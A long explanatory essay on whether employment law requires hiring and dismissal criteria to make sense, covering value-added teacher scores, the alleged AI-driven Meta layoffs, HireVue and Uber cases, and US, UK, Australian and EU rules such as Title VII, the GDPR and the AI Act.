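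In a companion paper, Chetty and colleagues reported that pupils of high-scoring teachers were more likely to go to college and earned more as adults. This matters because a test score is only a target, and a teacher could raise it by drilling pupils in exam technique. Jesse Rothstein later repeated the analysis with North Carolina data and argued that the test based on teachers' moves was flawed and that the teachers' scores were moderately biased. Chetty and colleagues disputed this.

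The height study is compatible with this defence. A bathroom scale that reads 3 kilos too high on some days and 3 kilos too low on others is unbiased. A researcher could use it to estimate the average weight of a thousand people quite accurately, but it would be a poor way to decide whether one boxer is under the weight limit. Similarly, a district can learn a lot from value-added scores about whether a training course improves teaching, but to dismiss one teacher it needs several years of data and preferably someone who has watched the lessons.

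Chetty and colleagues also studied a period when teachers had little to gain from a high score. Once their jobs depend on the score, teachers have more reason to teach to the test or cheat, which may weaken the link between scores and good teaching.

### Pupils the teacher never taught

A value-added score is supposed to measure what a teacher did for their own pupils. Florida's Student Success Act of 2011 required districts to judge all teachers partly on pupils' progress, but the state had a formula only for the subjects and grades with standardised tests, which were maths in grades 4 to 8 and reading in grades 4 to 10 (Education Week, 2013). The teachers' unions complained that districts used a score for the whole school or results in another subject for all other teachers.

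Kim Cook taught first and second grade at an elementary school in Alachua County, where pupils were too young for the tests. Her rating depended partly on the test scores of older pupils at a different school. She and six other teachers sued, with the support of their unions.

If the purpose was to find out how well Cook taught, the number was useless. The *Brief of Education Law and Educational Measurement Professors as Amici Curiae* (2014) similarly argues that using value-added models this way contradicts their purpose and has no scholarly support. It also argues that this use would undermine the state's aim of giving teachers a reason to improve, since a teacher can't do much about the results of children in someone else's classroom.

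A federal trial judge, Mark Walker, still ruled against the teachers in 2014. He acknowledged that the system was unfair but held that it was constitutional (WGCU News, 2014). A federal appeals court upheld his ruling in *Kim Cook v. Gary Chartrand* (2015), also known as *Cook v. Bennett*. It applied rational basis review, the most lenient test in American constitutional law, under which a policy survives if officials could rationally have believed that it would serve a legitimate purpose. Judge Jill Pryor wrote that the formula might not be the best way to improve pupils' performance "or may even be a poor one" (CBS News), but that it was still rational to think it would help.

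One could believe that a score for the whole school might encourage a music teacher to help with reading. But the score would then be an incentive for teamwork, not a measure of how well the music teacher teaches. It might justify a shared bonus, but it is a bad reason to dismiss one teacher and keep another, because both have the same score. Florida had already changed the law in 2013 to base classroom teachers' ratings on pupils they taught, but the appeals court still decided the case.

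### A score that nobody could check

Houston's teachers at least received scores based on their own pupils. The Houston Independent School District bought a value-added system called EVAAS from the software company SAS. According to Courthouse News, the district introduced it in 2012 and soon announced a goal of dismissing 85 per cent of the teachers it rated ineffective. SAS treated its algorithms as trade secrets and didn't share them with the teachers or even the district.

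The teachers' union sued. In *Houston Federation of Teachers, Local 2415 v. Houston Independent School District* (2017), Magistrate Judge Stephen Smith rejected the claim that the scores were so unrelated to good teaching that using them was irrational. Like the judges in Florida, he applied a very lenient standard, and he didn't find that the scores were accurate. But he refused to dismiss the claim that the district had denied teachers a fair procedure. Public school teachers in Texas facing dismissal have a right to see the evidence in enough detail to show that it is mistaken, and a teacher who has only a final number can't do this.

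An error in such a system could come from a typing mistake in one pupil's record or from a fault in the code. Errors in value-added scores are unusually awkward to correct because the model predicts each pupil's result from data about other pupils, so a correction for one teacher can slightly change the scores of others. Smith noted that the district was unwilling to rerun the analysis to fix individual mistakes. Even a teacher who proved an error could therefore be left with the wrong score.

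The case was settled before trial, so no court decided whether EVAAS had picked out the wrong teachers. The district agreed to restrict its use of value-added scores, to set up a panel of staff and managers to discuss teacher appraisal, and to pay $237,000 in legal costs, according to the union AFT. Without access to the calculations, the teachers couldn't easily have proved that EVAAS had picked out the wrong people. People can't check whether a secret criterion is relevant, so in practice a complaint about procedure may have to succeed before anyone can complain about relevance.

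### From 14 to 1 in a year

Sheri Lederman, a teacher in Great Neck, New York, persuaded a court that her score made no sense. *Teacher growth score capricious and arbitrary judge rules* (2016), a post on the blog mathbabe, describes how she received 14 points out of 20 for her pupils' growth one year and 1 the next, although her pupils did well on the state tests both years. Because of the second score, the state rated her "ineffective" on that part of her annual review.

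New York used growth percentiles (Education Week, 2016), which rank each pupil against others with similar earlier results, rather than a value-added model in the strict sense. The state's lawyer told the court that the score was rational because Lederman's pupils had done worse than 98 per cent of similar pupils, according to NYSSBA's *L.I. teacher's lawsuit on evaluation rating is microcosm of issues* (2015).

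Pupils who are doing very well can still rank low for growth. Suppose a girl answers 58 of 60 questions correctly one year and 56 the next. If most pupils who started with 58 stay at 57 or above, she ranks near the bottom because of a question or two. She also had almost no room to improve. In a small class, a few such pupils can determine the teacher's score.

In *Matter of Lederman v King* (2016), Acting Justice Roger McDonough set aside Lederman's score and rating as "arbitrary and capricious". *Union to continue fight for meaningful evaluation system* (the union NYSUT, 2016) quotes his finding of "convincing and detailed evidence of bias", including the disproportionate effects of small classes and high-performing pupils. He also criticised the state for sorting teachers into categories along a bell curve. If officials put a fixed share of teachers in the lowest category, some will be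 rated "ineffective" even when everyone teaches well.

Dismissing a fixed share of staff is easier to defend in a redundancy, where an employer has to lose a certain number of people however good they are. It makes no sense as a way to find out who is incompetent. An employer that uses one ranking for both purposes may tell competent people that they failed.

McDonough's ruling applied only to Lederman. She had also asked him to forbid the state's growth measures, but he held that this request was moot because New York had recently suspended the use of state test scores in evaluations for four years. Education Week thought the ruling was the first in which a court had sided with a teacher over such an evaluation method. Lederman had strong evidence about her own case, including two very different scores for similar results. McDonough could ask whether the state had treated her reasonably,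 while the Florida judges asked only whether anybody could rationally have adopted the policy.

### Keystrokes and tokens at Meta

Office workers take no annual test, but their work leaves plenty of data on company computers. Twenty-six Meta employees sued in July 2026 over layoffs that cut about 8,000 jobs, roughly a tenth of the company's workforce. Carrier Management (2026) reported that the case appeared to be the first against a major American company over the alleged use of AI in choosing whom to lay off.

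The employees allege that Meta chose whom to lay off using AI-assisted performance reviews, counts of how much each person used AI, software agents trained on employees' own messages and documents, and productivity scores drawn from keystrokes, mouse activity, screen content and browser history (Sellers, 2026, *Judge won't block Meta layoffs over AI discrimination claims*). According to the complaint, these systems kept running while people were on approved leave, so those people's scores fell.

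In *26 Meta employees sue, alleging AI-driven layoff picks hit workers*, Ortutay and Olson (2026) reported that all 26 plaintiffs had taken protected leave and had requested or received an accommodation for a disability. Eight are women who took maternity or pregnancy-related leave, and four are men who took parental leave. One man says a manager warned him that taking medical leave would get him selected for the layoffs.

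Meta denies nearly all of this. Linh Doan, one of its personnel directors, declared that business leaders made the selections using job level, past performance ratings, tenure, location, job function, specialised skills and the efficiency of reporting structures. Doan also said that AI made none of the selections and that no plaintiff lost their job because of leave or disability. *Meta employees' lawsuit shows that if AI fires you, proving it is...* (Wiessner, 2026) reports that Meta has denied considering employees' AI usage when choosing whom to dismiss or reviewing performance.

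If a company did use the alleged criteria, some would be hard to defend as measures of work. A token is a short piece of text that a language model reads or writes, so a token count measures how much someone uses AI, not what they achieve with it. A programmer who fixes a fault with one short request would score lower than a colleague who pastes in the whole program ten times and fixes nothing. Even if a company wants to measure use because it wants its staff to adopt AI, an employee could raise their count without doing useful work, for example by leaving a chatbot summarising the same document overnight.

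Keystroke counts have a similar problem. Someone who spends the morning reading a contract types very little, even if they find a clause that saves the company a million dollars.

Meta's list of criteria doesn't fully answer the allegations, because it includes past performance ratings, which the plaintiffs say depended partly on how far employees had adopted AI. If they did, a manager's choices could still depend on whatever the software had counted, even if the manager never looked at a dashboard. Meta says the ratings didn't depend on AI adoption, and if that is right, they may be a sensible criterion.

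### What the judge decided

The employees had signed agreements to take disputes to arbitration, a private process that replaces a court case. They could ask the court only for temporary help, and wanted it to stop Meta from completing the layoffs during arbitration.

District Judge William Orrick refused in mid-July. He found that the case raised "serious questions going to the merits", a lower bar than finding that the employees would probably win. But he had two conflicting accounts and no tested evidence, and the employees, in his words, "were not in the rooms where it happened". According to Wiessner, Orrick said he had to take Meta at its word because the employees couldn't rebut its account.

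The judge also held that money awarded later by an arbitrator could make up for most of the harm, including lost pay, health coverage and shares. This was the main obstacle to emergency relief. MLex's *US judge denies temporary restraining order for laid off Meta employees* (2026) quotes him as saying he was not "downplaying the serious consequences of being laid off". He was less sure about four plaintiffs whose visas Meta sponsored, because they might have only 60 days to find a new sponsor, change their status or leave the country. He asked Meta for more information about them.

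At a hearing on 24 August, Orrick said the employees were unlikely to get a longer-lasting order either. The record hadn't persuaded him that they would probably succeed, and he thought arbitration suited their claims better (Miller, 2026, *US judge skeptical of Meta workers' AI layoff claims, points to arbitration*). In arbitration, they can ask for an independent audit of the layoff decisions.

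An audit could show whether taking leave made dismissal more likely, which the 26 stories can't. Suppose 5,000 Meta employees had recently taken leave. If the 8,000 jobs cut were a tenth of the workforce and leave made no difference, about 500 of those employees would have lost their jobs, so it would be easy to find 26. If 1,000 had lost their jobs, the excess would need explaining. An auditor could compare people who took leave with colleagues who had the same job, level and rating, and then check whether leave had lowered the ratings.

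### Twelve weeks away

A count of output can penalise leave without anyone intending it. In an invented example, Maya and Tom handle insurance claims for the same firm. Over 26 weeks, Maya closes 100 claims a week for 14 weeks and is on parental leave for the other 12. Tom closes 70 a week for all 26. The firm's software divides each person's total by 26.

| | Claims closed | Divided by 26 weeks | Divided by weeks worked |
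|---|---|---|---|
| Maya | 1,400 | 54 | 100 |
| Tom | 1,820 | 70 | 70 |

If the firm dismisses the person with the lower figure in the middle column, it loses the faster worker. The software's productivity figure for Maya actually measures how many weeks she was at work, which the firm already knew. Dividing the figure by weeks worked removes the penalty for absence.

This mismeasures the work and also treats groups unequally, since women take more pregnancy and caregiving leave than men. Lawyers for the Meta employees make that argument about Meta's alleged system. Because dividing everyone's total by 26 looks neutral, a firm might notice the error only by comparing how many men and women it selects for dismissal. But if it responded only by dismissing equal shares of men and women, the error would remain, and the firm might still dismiss a man because he took parental leave while keeping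 a slower man who didn't. Dividing each person's total by the weeks they worked would correct the error for both sexes.

In *When Neutral AI Metrics Aren't*, the law firm Holland & Hart similarly advises employers to check that people on protected leave had an equal opportunity to accumulate whatever a metric counts, and to test the method for unequal effects before completing a layoff.

Dividing by weeks worked doesn't deal with every case. An average over 14 weeks is less certain than one over 26. If each week's luck is independent, the standard error is about 36 per cent larger, so a small gap between Maya and Tom would mean less than it seems. Maya's average may also be lower because she spent her last week before leave handing over files and her first week back reading email. If she had been away for all 26 weeks, there would be nothing to divide, and the firm would have to look at an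 earlier period.

Correcting for leave also doesn't show whether closed claims are a good measure of work. Suppose customers successfully dispute 35 of the 100 claims that Maya closes each week, but only 5 of Tom's 70. Each of them then settles 65 claims properly, and Maya leaves 30 more than Tom for somebody else to sort out. Or perhaps the firm gives Maya the difficult claims because she is good at them, and a third of those end in a dispute whoever handles them. The firm can't tell which is true from the number of closed claims alone.

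### When a person signs off

The fact that a person made a dismissal decision doesn't show that the person relied on anything relevant. Employers often answer complaints about automated dismissal by saying that a person decided, which may be true and may matter in law.

In 2020 Estée Lauder made make-up artists in Britain reapply for their jobs, partly through a video interview that HireVue's software scored. One of the artists, Anthea Mairoudhiou, told the BBC that she did well in an assessment of her skills but lost her job after the software marked down her body language. She and two colleagues later settled with the company, so no court examined the scores.

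Estée Lauder already knew how well these women applied make-up and served customers. An interview score adds little to such a record, much as shoe colour added little to the coach's time trials, and it can make the decision worse. Suppose the record has a correlation of 0.6 with how good someone really is at the job, and the video score has a correlation of 0.24, the figure Liff and colleagues reported for HireVue's later competency scores. Suppose also that the two are related only because both reflect ability. Combining them with the best weights raises the correlation from 0.6 to about 0.62. Giving them equal weight lowers it to about 0.56, so an employer that did this would choose better without the video score.

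Drivers for the ride companies Uber and Ola relied instead on European data protection law, which gives people rights when software alone makes an important decision about them. Several drivers in Britain and Portugal had lost access to Uber's app after the company accused them of fraud, and they sued in Amsterdam, where Uber has its international headquarters.

In February 2021 the Amsterdam district court ordered Uber to reinstate six drivers, but only by default, because Uber hadn't defended the case. In March, in a case Uber did defend, the court rejected the claims of another group of drivers. It accepted Uber's explanation that staff had reviewed the evidence before closing the drivers' accounts.

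The Amsterdam Court of Appeal largely disagreed in April 2023. It held that Uber hadn't shown that the staff's involvement was much more than symbolic, and it ordered the company to tell drivers about the reasoning behind the decisions. Uber had argued that disclosure would help fraudsters and reveal trade secrets. This worry is reasonable for some details of a fraud detector, such as an exact threshold that a driver could stay just below. But drivers need to know which journeys looked suspicious before they can explain, for example, that they took a strange route because a bridge was closed.

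The Ola case was mostly about pay and the allocation of work. In 2021 the district court found that Ola's software deducted money from drivers' earnings without meaningful human involvement. In 2023 the appeal court required Ola to explain more about how it used fraud scores and earnings profiles.

Neither ruling established that the companies' signals failed to detect fraud, but the drivers won a right to information that might help them show it. This right helps them more than the mere presence of a reviewer. A reviewer who sees only a fraud score of 0.93 will probably agree with it, while one who can see the map, phone the driver and reverse the decision might find the closed bridge.

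### How often does software choose who goes?

Nobody knows how many people lose their jobs because of a software score. Employers don't have to publish the figure, and the people affected often can't tell that a score was the reason. Wiessner reports that lawyers had predicted a wave of lawsuits over AI at work and that few have appeared. Workers rarely know how an employer used the software, and most American workers have signed arbitration agreements. Arbitration is confidential, so an employee who proves that a system is faulty may be unable to tell other employees. The small number of lawsuits is therefore weak evidence that the practice is rare.

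Surveys of managers are of little help in finding out how AI is used in dismissals. In a 2025 poll of American managers by the website Resume Builder, about 60 per cent said they used AI in decisions about their staff, and roughly two-thirds of those said they used it for layoffs. A manager could truthfully say this after asking a chatbot to soften the wording of a dismissal letter or after letting software rank the whole department, but only the ranking affects who loses a job.

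The better figures come from particular workplaces. In 2019 The Verge published a letter in which a lawyer for Amazon said the company had dismissed about 300 full-time workers at a Baltimore warehouse for low productivity in a little over a year. Amazon's system tracked each worker's rate and produced warnings and dismissals automatically, though the company said supervisors could override it. Scanning parcels is closer to a warehouse worker's job than typing is to a lawyer's, so the criterion had some relevance. It could still misjudge a worker's performance if a conveyor belt broke down or one worker got all the heavy boxes.

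We also can't tell from a score's use in evaluations how often people lose their jobs because of it. The Florida Department of Education's *2014-2015 Annual Legislative Report on Teacher Evaluation* shows that about a third of classroom teachers had evaluations that included value-added data, but 98.4 per cent of teachers received one of the top two ratings. Either the scores rarely lowered anyone's evaluation enough to matter, or districts set the rest of the evaluation so generously that low scores made no difference. To find out how many teachers lost their jobs because of the scores, someone would have to recalculate each evaluation without them and see whose rating changed.

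## Does the law require a hiring or dismissal rule to make sense?

Many legal systems require an employer to have a valid reason for dismissing someone, but few require one for rejecting an applicant. An employer that chooses applicants by phone number therefore usually runs less legal risk than one that chooses whom to dismiss by staff number. In most of the United States, a private employer may do both, as long as the rule doesn't disadvantage a protected group.

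### American courts look for a disparity first

The main American law on irrelevant hiring criteria is Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which forbids employers to discriminate by race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. In *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971) the Supreme Court applied it to neutral rules with unequal effects. Duke Power, an electricity company with a history of segregated jobs, required a high-school diploma and passing scores on general aptitude tests for its better positions. These requirements kept out far more Black than white workers, and employees who had got the same jobs earlier without a diploma were doing them well. The Court wrote that tests "must measure the person for the job and not the person in the abstract".

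Courts reach that requirement only at the second of the three steps Congress wrote into the statute in 1991, so it is not a general demand that hiring tests make sense.

1. The applicant shows that a particular practice causes a disparate impact on a protected group.
2. The employer shows that the practice is "job related for the position in question and consistent with business necessity".
3. If the employer succeeds, the applicant can still win by showing that it refuses to adopt an equally effective practice with less impact.

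Suppose Dana sues the employer that hires everyone whose phone number ends in 7. The rule hires the same share of groups A and B, so she can't show a disparity and the case ends at the first step. The employer never has to explain how phone numbers relate to bookkeeping. But if fewer members of B are qualified, an employer that uses the work test might have to defend it in court, even though the test finds many more qualified people than the phone rule does.

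The Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures follow the same order. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII, adopted them with three other federal bodies in 1978. They describe in detail how to validate a test but don't require a validity study if the test has no adverse impact.

An employer with a senseless rule can lose this protection by accident. If it switches from the last digit to the area code, which is no more senseless, it might hire 12 per cent of A (72 people) and 7 per cent of B (28 people), a ratio of 0.58. It would then have to show that area codes are job-related, and it couldn't.

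Disability law is a partial exception. Under the Americans with Disabilities Act, an employer may have to justify a test that screens out even one person because of a disability, so the person can challenge it without statistics about a group.

### The federal retreat

The federal government has been withdrawing from disparate-impact enforcement since April 2025, when President Trump signed Executive Order 14281. According to Seyfarth Shaw's *EEOC-Initiated Litigation* (2026), the order directs the EEOC to eliminate such claims from its enforcement work. The agency closed its pending disparate-impact complaints in September 2025. Workers can still sue, but without the agency's investigators, they have to find out for themselves how a hiring tool works.

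In June 2026 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel went further. It concluded in *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026) that the Guidelines are unconstitutional, because the fear of liability for unequal results pushes employers to make decisions based on race. The office would presume that aptitude tests, background checks and university entrance scores are job-related, and would hold employers liable only for "irrational or arbitrary practices with no plausible job-relatedness".

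On this reading, disparate-impact law would mostly be a law against senseless rules that have unequal effects. But "plausible" is a low standard. A rule that favours Firefox users would probably meet it, because someone can suggest that installing a browser shows initiative, whether or not this is true. A rule based on the last digit of a phone number would fail, but no court would examine it unless it disadvantaged a group.

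The opinion binds only the EEOC and changes neither the statute nor any court ruling, according to Epstein Becker Green's *The Death of Disparate Impact*. Husch Blackwell's *EEOC Rescinds 40-Year-Old Guidance* reports that former agency leaders object to the presumption that selection procedures are job-related and to the opinion's reliance on a concurrence by Justice Scalia that no other justice joined. In *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age*, former EEOC chair Burrows (2026) argues that the 1964 Act requires employers to answer whether any screening device measures what the job requires. This describes the second step well, but courts reach that step only if there is a disparity.

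The EEOC is also trying to withdraw the Guidelines. It sent the proposed rescission to the White House for review, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. The National Law Review reported that the government's agenda projected a final rule in November 2026, to take effect in January 2027. No final rule seems to have appeared by the end of November.

The federal government does have to use job-relevant criteria when it hires its own staff. The Office of Personnel Management removed the Uniform Guidelines from its hiring regulations in July 2026, but NT Lakis' *OPM Removes Uniform Guidelines References from Federal Hiring Regulations* reports that agencies must still use job-related, professionally developed selection procedures. This duty applies even if a procedure affects all groups equally, so a federal agency couldn't select applicants by their phone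 numbers.

### Does an unexplained correlation count as job-related?

James Grimmelmann and Daniel Westreich wrote *Incomprehensible Discrimination* (2017) as a judgment by the supreme court of an imaginary state. In the case, applicants show that an employer's model rejects more members of a protected group. The employer answers that the model's scores correlate with job performance, but nobody can explain why. The court rules that the employer must show that the scores explain job performance, not only that they correlate with it.

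One reason for such a rule is that the model may have learned to detect the group. Suppose members of B do worse at a firm because their managers train them badly. A model could predict performance by inferring membership of B from postcodes and hobbies, and the correlation between those features and performance would be real. An employer that doesn't know how its model works can't rule this out, and it is better placed than the applicants to investigate.

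The Guidelines are less demanding. They accept a statistical relationship between a test and important parts of the work, normally one that would arise by chance less than 5 per cent of the time, and they set no minimum size for that relationship. Solon Barocas and Andrew Selbst warned in *Big Data's Disparate Impact* (2016) that employers could defend data mining fairly easily under such a standard, because data mining is designed to find correlations.

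Under Grimmelmann and Westreich's rule, a firm that prefers to hire Firefox users would have to find out whether using the browser reflects initiative or just owning a computer. But the rule could also exclude useful tools, because a model that combines 300 answers might predict performance better than any interview without anyone finding a simple explanation for it. A more modest rule would require the firm to show that the scores still predict good work among members of B alone. A model that had only learned to recognise members of B would fail that test.

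### The case against Workday

The best-known American lawsuit over hiring software, *Mobley v. Workday*, has mostly been about disparity and who is responsible for it. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, said he had applied for more than 100 jobs through companies that used Workday's software and been rejected every time. He sued Workday instead of the employers. Workday replied that it wasn't an employer, but Maynard Nexsen's *Emerging Liability for AI-Driven Hiring Tools* explains that the court let the claims proceed because Mobley had adequately alleged that Workday acted as its clients' agent.

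In May 2025 the court gave preliminary approval for other applicants over 40 to join Mobley's age claim. It found that they had enough in common because he had alleged a single policy of using Workday's recommendation system to score, sort, rank or screen applicants, according to Akin Gump's *District Court Grants Preliminary Certification of Collective Action for Discrimination Claim*. Workday argued in January 2026 that the federal age discrimination law doesn't protect applicants from disparate impact, HR Dive reports. The judge let the claim continue in March.

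None of these rulings decided whether the software finds good workers. Workday could defend itself against the age claim by showing that it relied on a reasonable factor other than age, which is easier to show than business necessity. A court would need to look closely at what the recommendations measure only if Workday raised that defense. If the software rejected people at random, the age claim would fail, because applicants of 30 and 60 would have the same chance of rejection. The Office of Legal Counsel's opinion expressly does not address age claims.

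### An audit without a validity test

New York City's Local Law 144, which the city began enforcing in July 2023, requires employers that use certain automated tools for hiring or promotion to have an independent auditor calculate impact ratios each year by sex and by race or ethnicity. Employers must publish a summary and tell candidates which qualifications and characteristics the tool will use. The law sets no minimum ratio and doesn't require the auditor to check whether the tool finds good workers. A model that selected candidates by phone number could show almost no disparity in such an audit.

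For *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and colleagues had 155 students check the websites of 391 employers. They found only 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. This doesn't show that the other employers broke the law, because the law covers only tools that replace or substantially assist human discretion, and each employer decides whether its tool does. An employer with an embarrassing ratio can avoid publishing it by deciding that its recruiters have the final say.

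In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller reported on the city's enforcement. The responsible agency had checked 32 companies and found one problem. The comptroller's auditors checked the same companies and found at least 17 possible violations. The agency had received two complaints in two years. Applicants are unlikely to complain about a missing audit if they don't know an employer used the software.

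American rules also affect products that vendors sell abroad. *What does it mean to 'solve' the problem of discrimination in hiring?* (Sánchez-Monedero, Dencik and Edwards, 2019) examines three hiring systems used in Britain. The American vendor pymetrics had built an auditing tool around the US threshold of 0.8, and HireVue also measured bias by an American standard. British law has no such threshold. Courts there ask whether a neutral rule puts a group at a disadvantage and, if so, whether the employer can justify it as proportionate. This test also starts with a disparity, so it wouldn't help Dana.

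### When dismissal needs a reason

In many countries an employee can challenge a dismissal without showing any disparity. The International Labour Organization's Convention 158 of 1982 allows dismissal only for a valid reason connected with the worker's capacity or conduct, or based on the operational requirements of the business. About 35 countries have ratified it, including Australia, France and Spain, but not Britain, Germany or the United States.

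Having a staff number that ends in 7 has nothing to do with a worker's capacity or conduct. But a firm that dismisses ten of its 100 bookkeepers may have a good operational reason to cut ten jobs and still use a senseless rule like this one to choose the ten people. Countries differ on whether courts may examine that choice. German courts may do so under the social criteria that employers must apply.

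British tribunals can too. Under the Employment Rights Act 1996, an employer has to show its reason for a dismissal and that the reason is on a short list, which includes capability, conduct and redundancy. The tribunal then considers whether the employer acted reasonably in treating that reason as enough to dismiss. For redundancies, *Williams v Compair Maxam* (1982) recommended selection criteria that can be checked objectively, such as attendance, efficiency, experience or length of service. An employer that selected people for redundancy by staff number would almost certainly lose.

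A British employer has a better chance of defending a weak criterion than a senseless one. Tribunals require only a method that a reasonable employer could have used, and appeal courts have discouraged them from re-marking individual scores. An employee whose productivity score was slightly wrong might therefore lose their claim. Most employees also need two years' service before they can bring one, although this is due to fall to six months on 1 January 2027.

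In an unfair dismissal claim, Australia's Fair Work Commission has to consider whether the employer had a valid reason related to the person's capacity or conduct. In *Selvachandran v Peteron Plastics* (1995), a court said that a valid reason must be "sound, defensible or well founded", and can never be capricious or fanciful. This is very close to a direct ban on senseless dismissals. But a dismissal is a genuine redundancy, and the employee can't claim unfair dismissal, if the employer no longer needs anyone to do the job, has consulted its staff properly and couldn't reasonably redeploy the person. In *UES v Harvey* (2012), the tribunal held that how the employer selected people doesn't affect whether a redundancy is genuine. An Australian firm might therefore be able to use staff numbers to select people for redundancy, but not to justify dismissing a single employee for poor work.

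American private employers mostly don't need a reason to dismiss someone. Under the doctrine of employment at will, they may do so "for good cause, for no cause or even for cause morally wrong", as a Tennessee court put it in 1884. Statutes against discrimination and retaliation make exceptions, and union contracts often require just cause. Montana is the only state that generally requires private employers to have good cause once an employee has completed a probationary period, and its statute defines good cause as reasonable, job-related grounds. In the other 49 states, a dismissed bookkeeper usually has to show a disparity, a broken contract or an unlawful reason. Public employees have more procedural rights, which helped the Houston teachers challenge their scores.

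None of these dismissal laws would help Dana, who never got the job. One practical reason the law treats hiring differently is that a tribunal can examine one employee's record, whereas a single vacancy may leave hundreds of applicants with a complaint.

### Banned methods

Legislators sometimes ban a doubtful method outright, so that nobody has to prove a disparity or wait for a dismissal. The US Employee Polygraph Protection Act of 1988 bars most private employers from using lie detectors on applicants. A polygraph records signs such as breathing, pulse and sweating, which can change because someone is lying or because they are nervous. In 1983, a congressional research office found some evidence for using polygraphs in criminal investigations but very little for using them to screen job applicants.

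Screening is harder partly because few applicants are dishonest. Suppose 50 of 1,000 applicants would steal, and a polygraph correctly classifies 90 per cent of both honest and dishonest people, which is generous. It flags 45 dishonest people and 95 honest ones, so about two-thirds of those who lose the job are honest.

The Act has large gaps. Governments may still use polygraphs on their own staff, and so may some security firms and drug companies. Private employers may also ask an employee to take a test if they are investigating a theft and reasonably suspect that employee. The ban covers devices that assess honesty, so it doesn't apply to a written questionnaire or a useless test of teamwork. Massachusetts has its own ban. An applicant there sued the pharmacy chain CVS over a HireVue video interview that he said worked as a lie detector, and in 2024 a federal judge refused to dismiss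 the case.

The EU's AI Act has banned software that infers people's emotions at work since February 2025, except for medical or safety reasons. The European Commission's guidance applies this to job applicants too. The Act's preamble cites serious doubts about the science, because people express emotions differently across cultures and situations, and even the same person isn't consistent. It also cites the imbalance of power at work and the intrusiveness of the technology, which a more accurate emotion detector would not resolve.

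This ban is also narrow. It applies to inferences from biometric data, such as a face or voice, so software may still look for anger in the text of an email. A personality trait isn't an emotion, so the ban may not cover a video tool that rates candidates as more conscientious when there is a bookshelf behind them. The evidence for such a tool may be no better than that for emotion recognition.

### Relevant data and reasonable inferences

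European data protection law comes closest to forbidding a senseless hiring rule. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) allows organisations to use only personal data that are "adequate, relevant and limited to what is necessary" for their purpose. An employer needs Dana's phone number to call her, but the number is irrelevant to whether she can keep books. Selecting applicants by phone number would seem to breach the GDPR even if the practice treated every group alike.

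The EU's Court of Justice applied this principle in a January 2025 ruling on the French railway company SNCF, which made customers choose "Monsieur" or "Madame" when they bought a ticket online. The Court held that the company didn't need this information to sell a ticket and could address everyone politely without it.

The GDPR's data minimisation principle requires the data an employer uses to be relevant, but a program can draw a senseless conclusion from relevant data. A résumé is relevant to hiring, so if software reads it and favours applicants who used a particular template, the employer can still say that it collected only what it needed. The GDPR also requires data to be accurate, but it is hard to tell whether a prediction such as "unlikely to stay two years" is inaccurate if the applicant is never hired.

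In *A Right to Reasonable Inferences* (2019), Sandra Wachter and Brent Mittelstadt proposed a right to fill this gap. It would apply when an organisation uses a high-risk inference for an important decision. An inference is high-risk if it is hard to verify and either invades privacy or damages someone's reputation. Before using such an inference, the organisation would have to explain three things.

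- Why the data are an acceptable basis for the inference
- Why the inference is relevant and acceptable for the decision
- Whether the data and methods are accurate and statistically reliable

People could challenge an unreasonable inference afterwards. A program that rewarded résumé templates would fail the second test, and one that inferred conscientiousness from a bookshelf would probably fail the third. The proposal isn't law, and people could still dispute what is "acceptable". Such disputes may be unavoidable if relevance depends partly on terms that applicants could accept.

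Wachter later argued that discrimination law is unlikely to fill the gap. Software sorts people into groups that rarely match the protected ones, and the Court of Justice has long resisted adding new protected groups.

Applicants in the EU do have rights to information. The GDPR restricts important decisions that software makes alone, and the Court of Justice ruled in 2023 that producing a score can count as such a decision if someone else relies heavily on it. In 2025 it held that people can ask for an understandable explanation of how an automated decision used their data, something the Amsterdam drivers had also sought. Dana could use this right to find out that her phone number decided the outcome, but she would then need a regulator or court to agree that it shouldn't have.

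### What the AI Act adds

The EU's AI Act also sets duties for "high-risk" systems, including many that employers use to recruit, promote, monitor or dismiss people. Providers will have to use data that are relevant to the system's purpose and examine their assumptions about what those data measure. They will also have to test the system and report its accuracy. Employers will have to arrange human oversight, inform the workers concerned, and make sure any input data they control are relevant.

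This is the closest current legislation comes to a validity requirement for hiring software, though it isn't a full one. A provider can report high accuracy in predicting the wrong target, such as the length of calls instead of the quality of service. Providers of employment systems also generally assess their own compliance. The Act doesn't cover software that only carries out rules people have written, so it would apply to the phone rule if a model had learned it from data but not if a manager had typed it in.

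These duties will apply from 2 December 2027. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amendment that entered into force in July postponed them. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* explains that the technical standards companies need to show compliance weren't ready. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) notes that not every AI system used in employment counts as high-risk. One that performs only a narrow procedural task may be exempt, but Cooley says that a provider relying on this exemption must still register the system.

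The EU's Platform Work Directive covers people who find work through apps such as Uber, and member states had until 2 December 2026 to put it into national law. A person, not software, must make any decision to suspend or close a worker's account. The platform has to give written reasons and review the decision if the worker asks. It may not process data about workers' emotional or psychological state or their private conversations. A platform that closed accounts based on the last digit of the account number would have to give that reason in writing, but the Directive has no general list of valid reasons. A worker would have to rely on national dismissal law or the GDPR to argue that the reason was a bad one.

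### State laws in America

California set the early baseline for state rules on automated decisions, according to Arnold & Porter's *Colorado Narrows Its AI Law, But the FTC Says That's Not Enough* (2026). The table lists the main rules for private employers in three states.

| Rule | Status in early December 2026 | Main duties | Would it stop an even-handed phone rule? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California civil rights regulations | In force since October 2025 | Avoid discriminatory effects and keep records for four years | No |
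| California privacy regulations | Covered businesses must comply from 1 January 2027 | Give notice, provide information and in some cases let people opt out | Not directly |
| Illinois Human Rights Act, as amended | In force since January 2026 | Avoid discriminatory effects and tell people about the use of AI | No |
| Colorado Senate Bill 26-189 | Takes effect on 1 January 2027, with enforcement on hold | Give notice and an explanation, correct data and offer human review | No |

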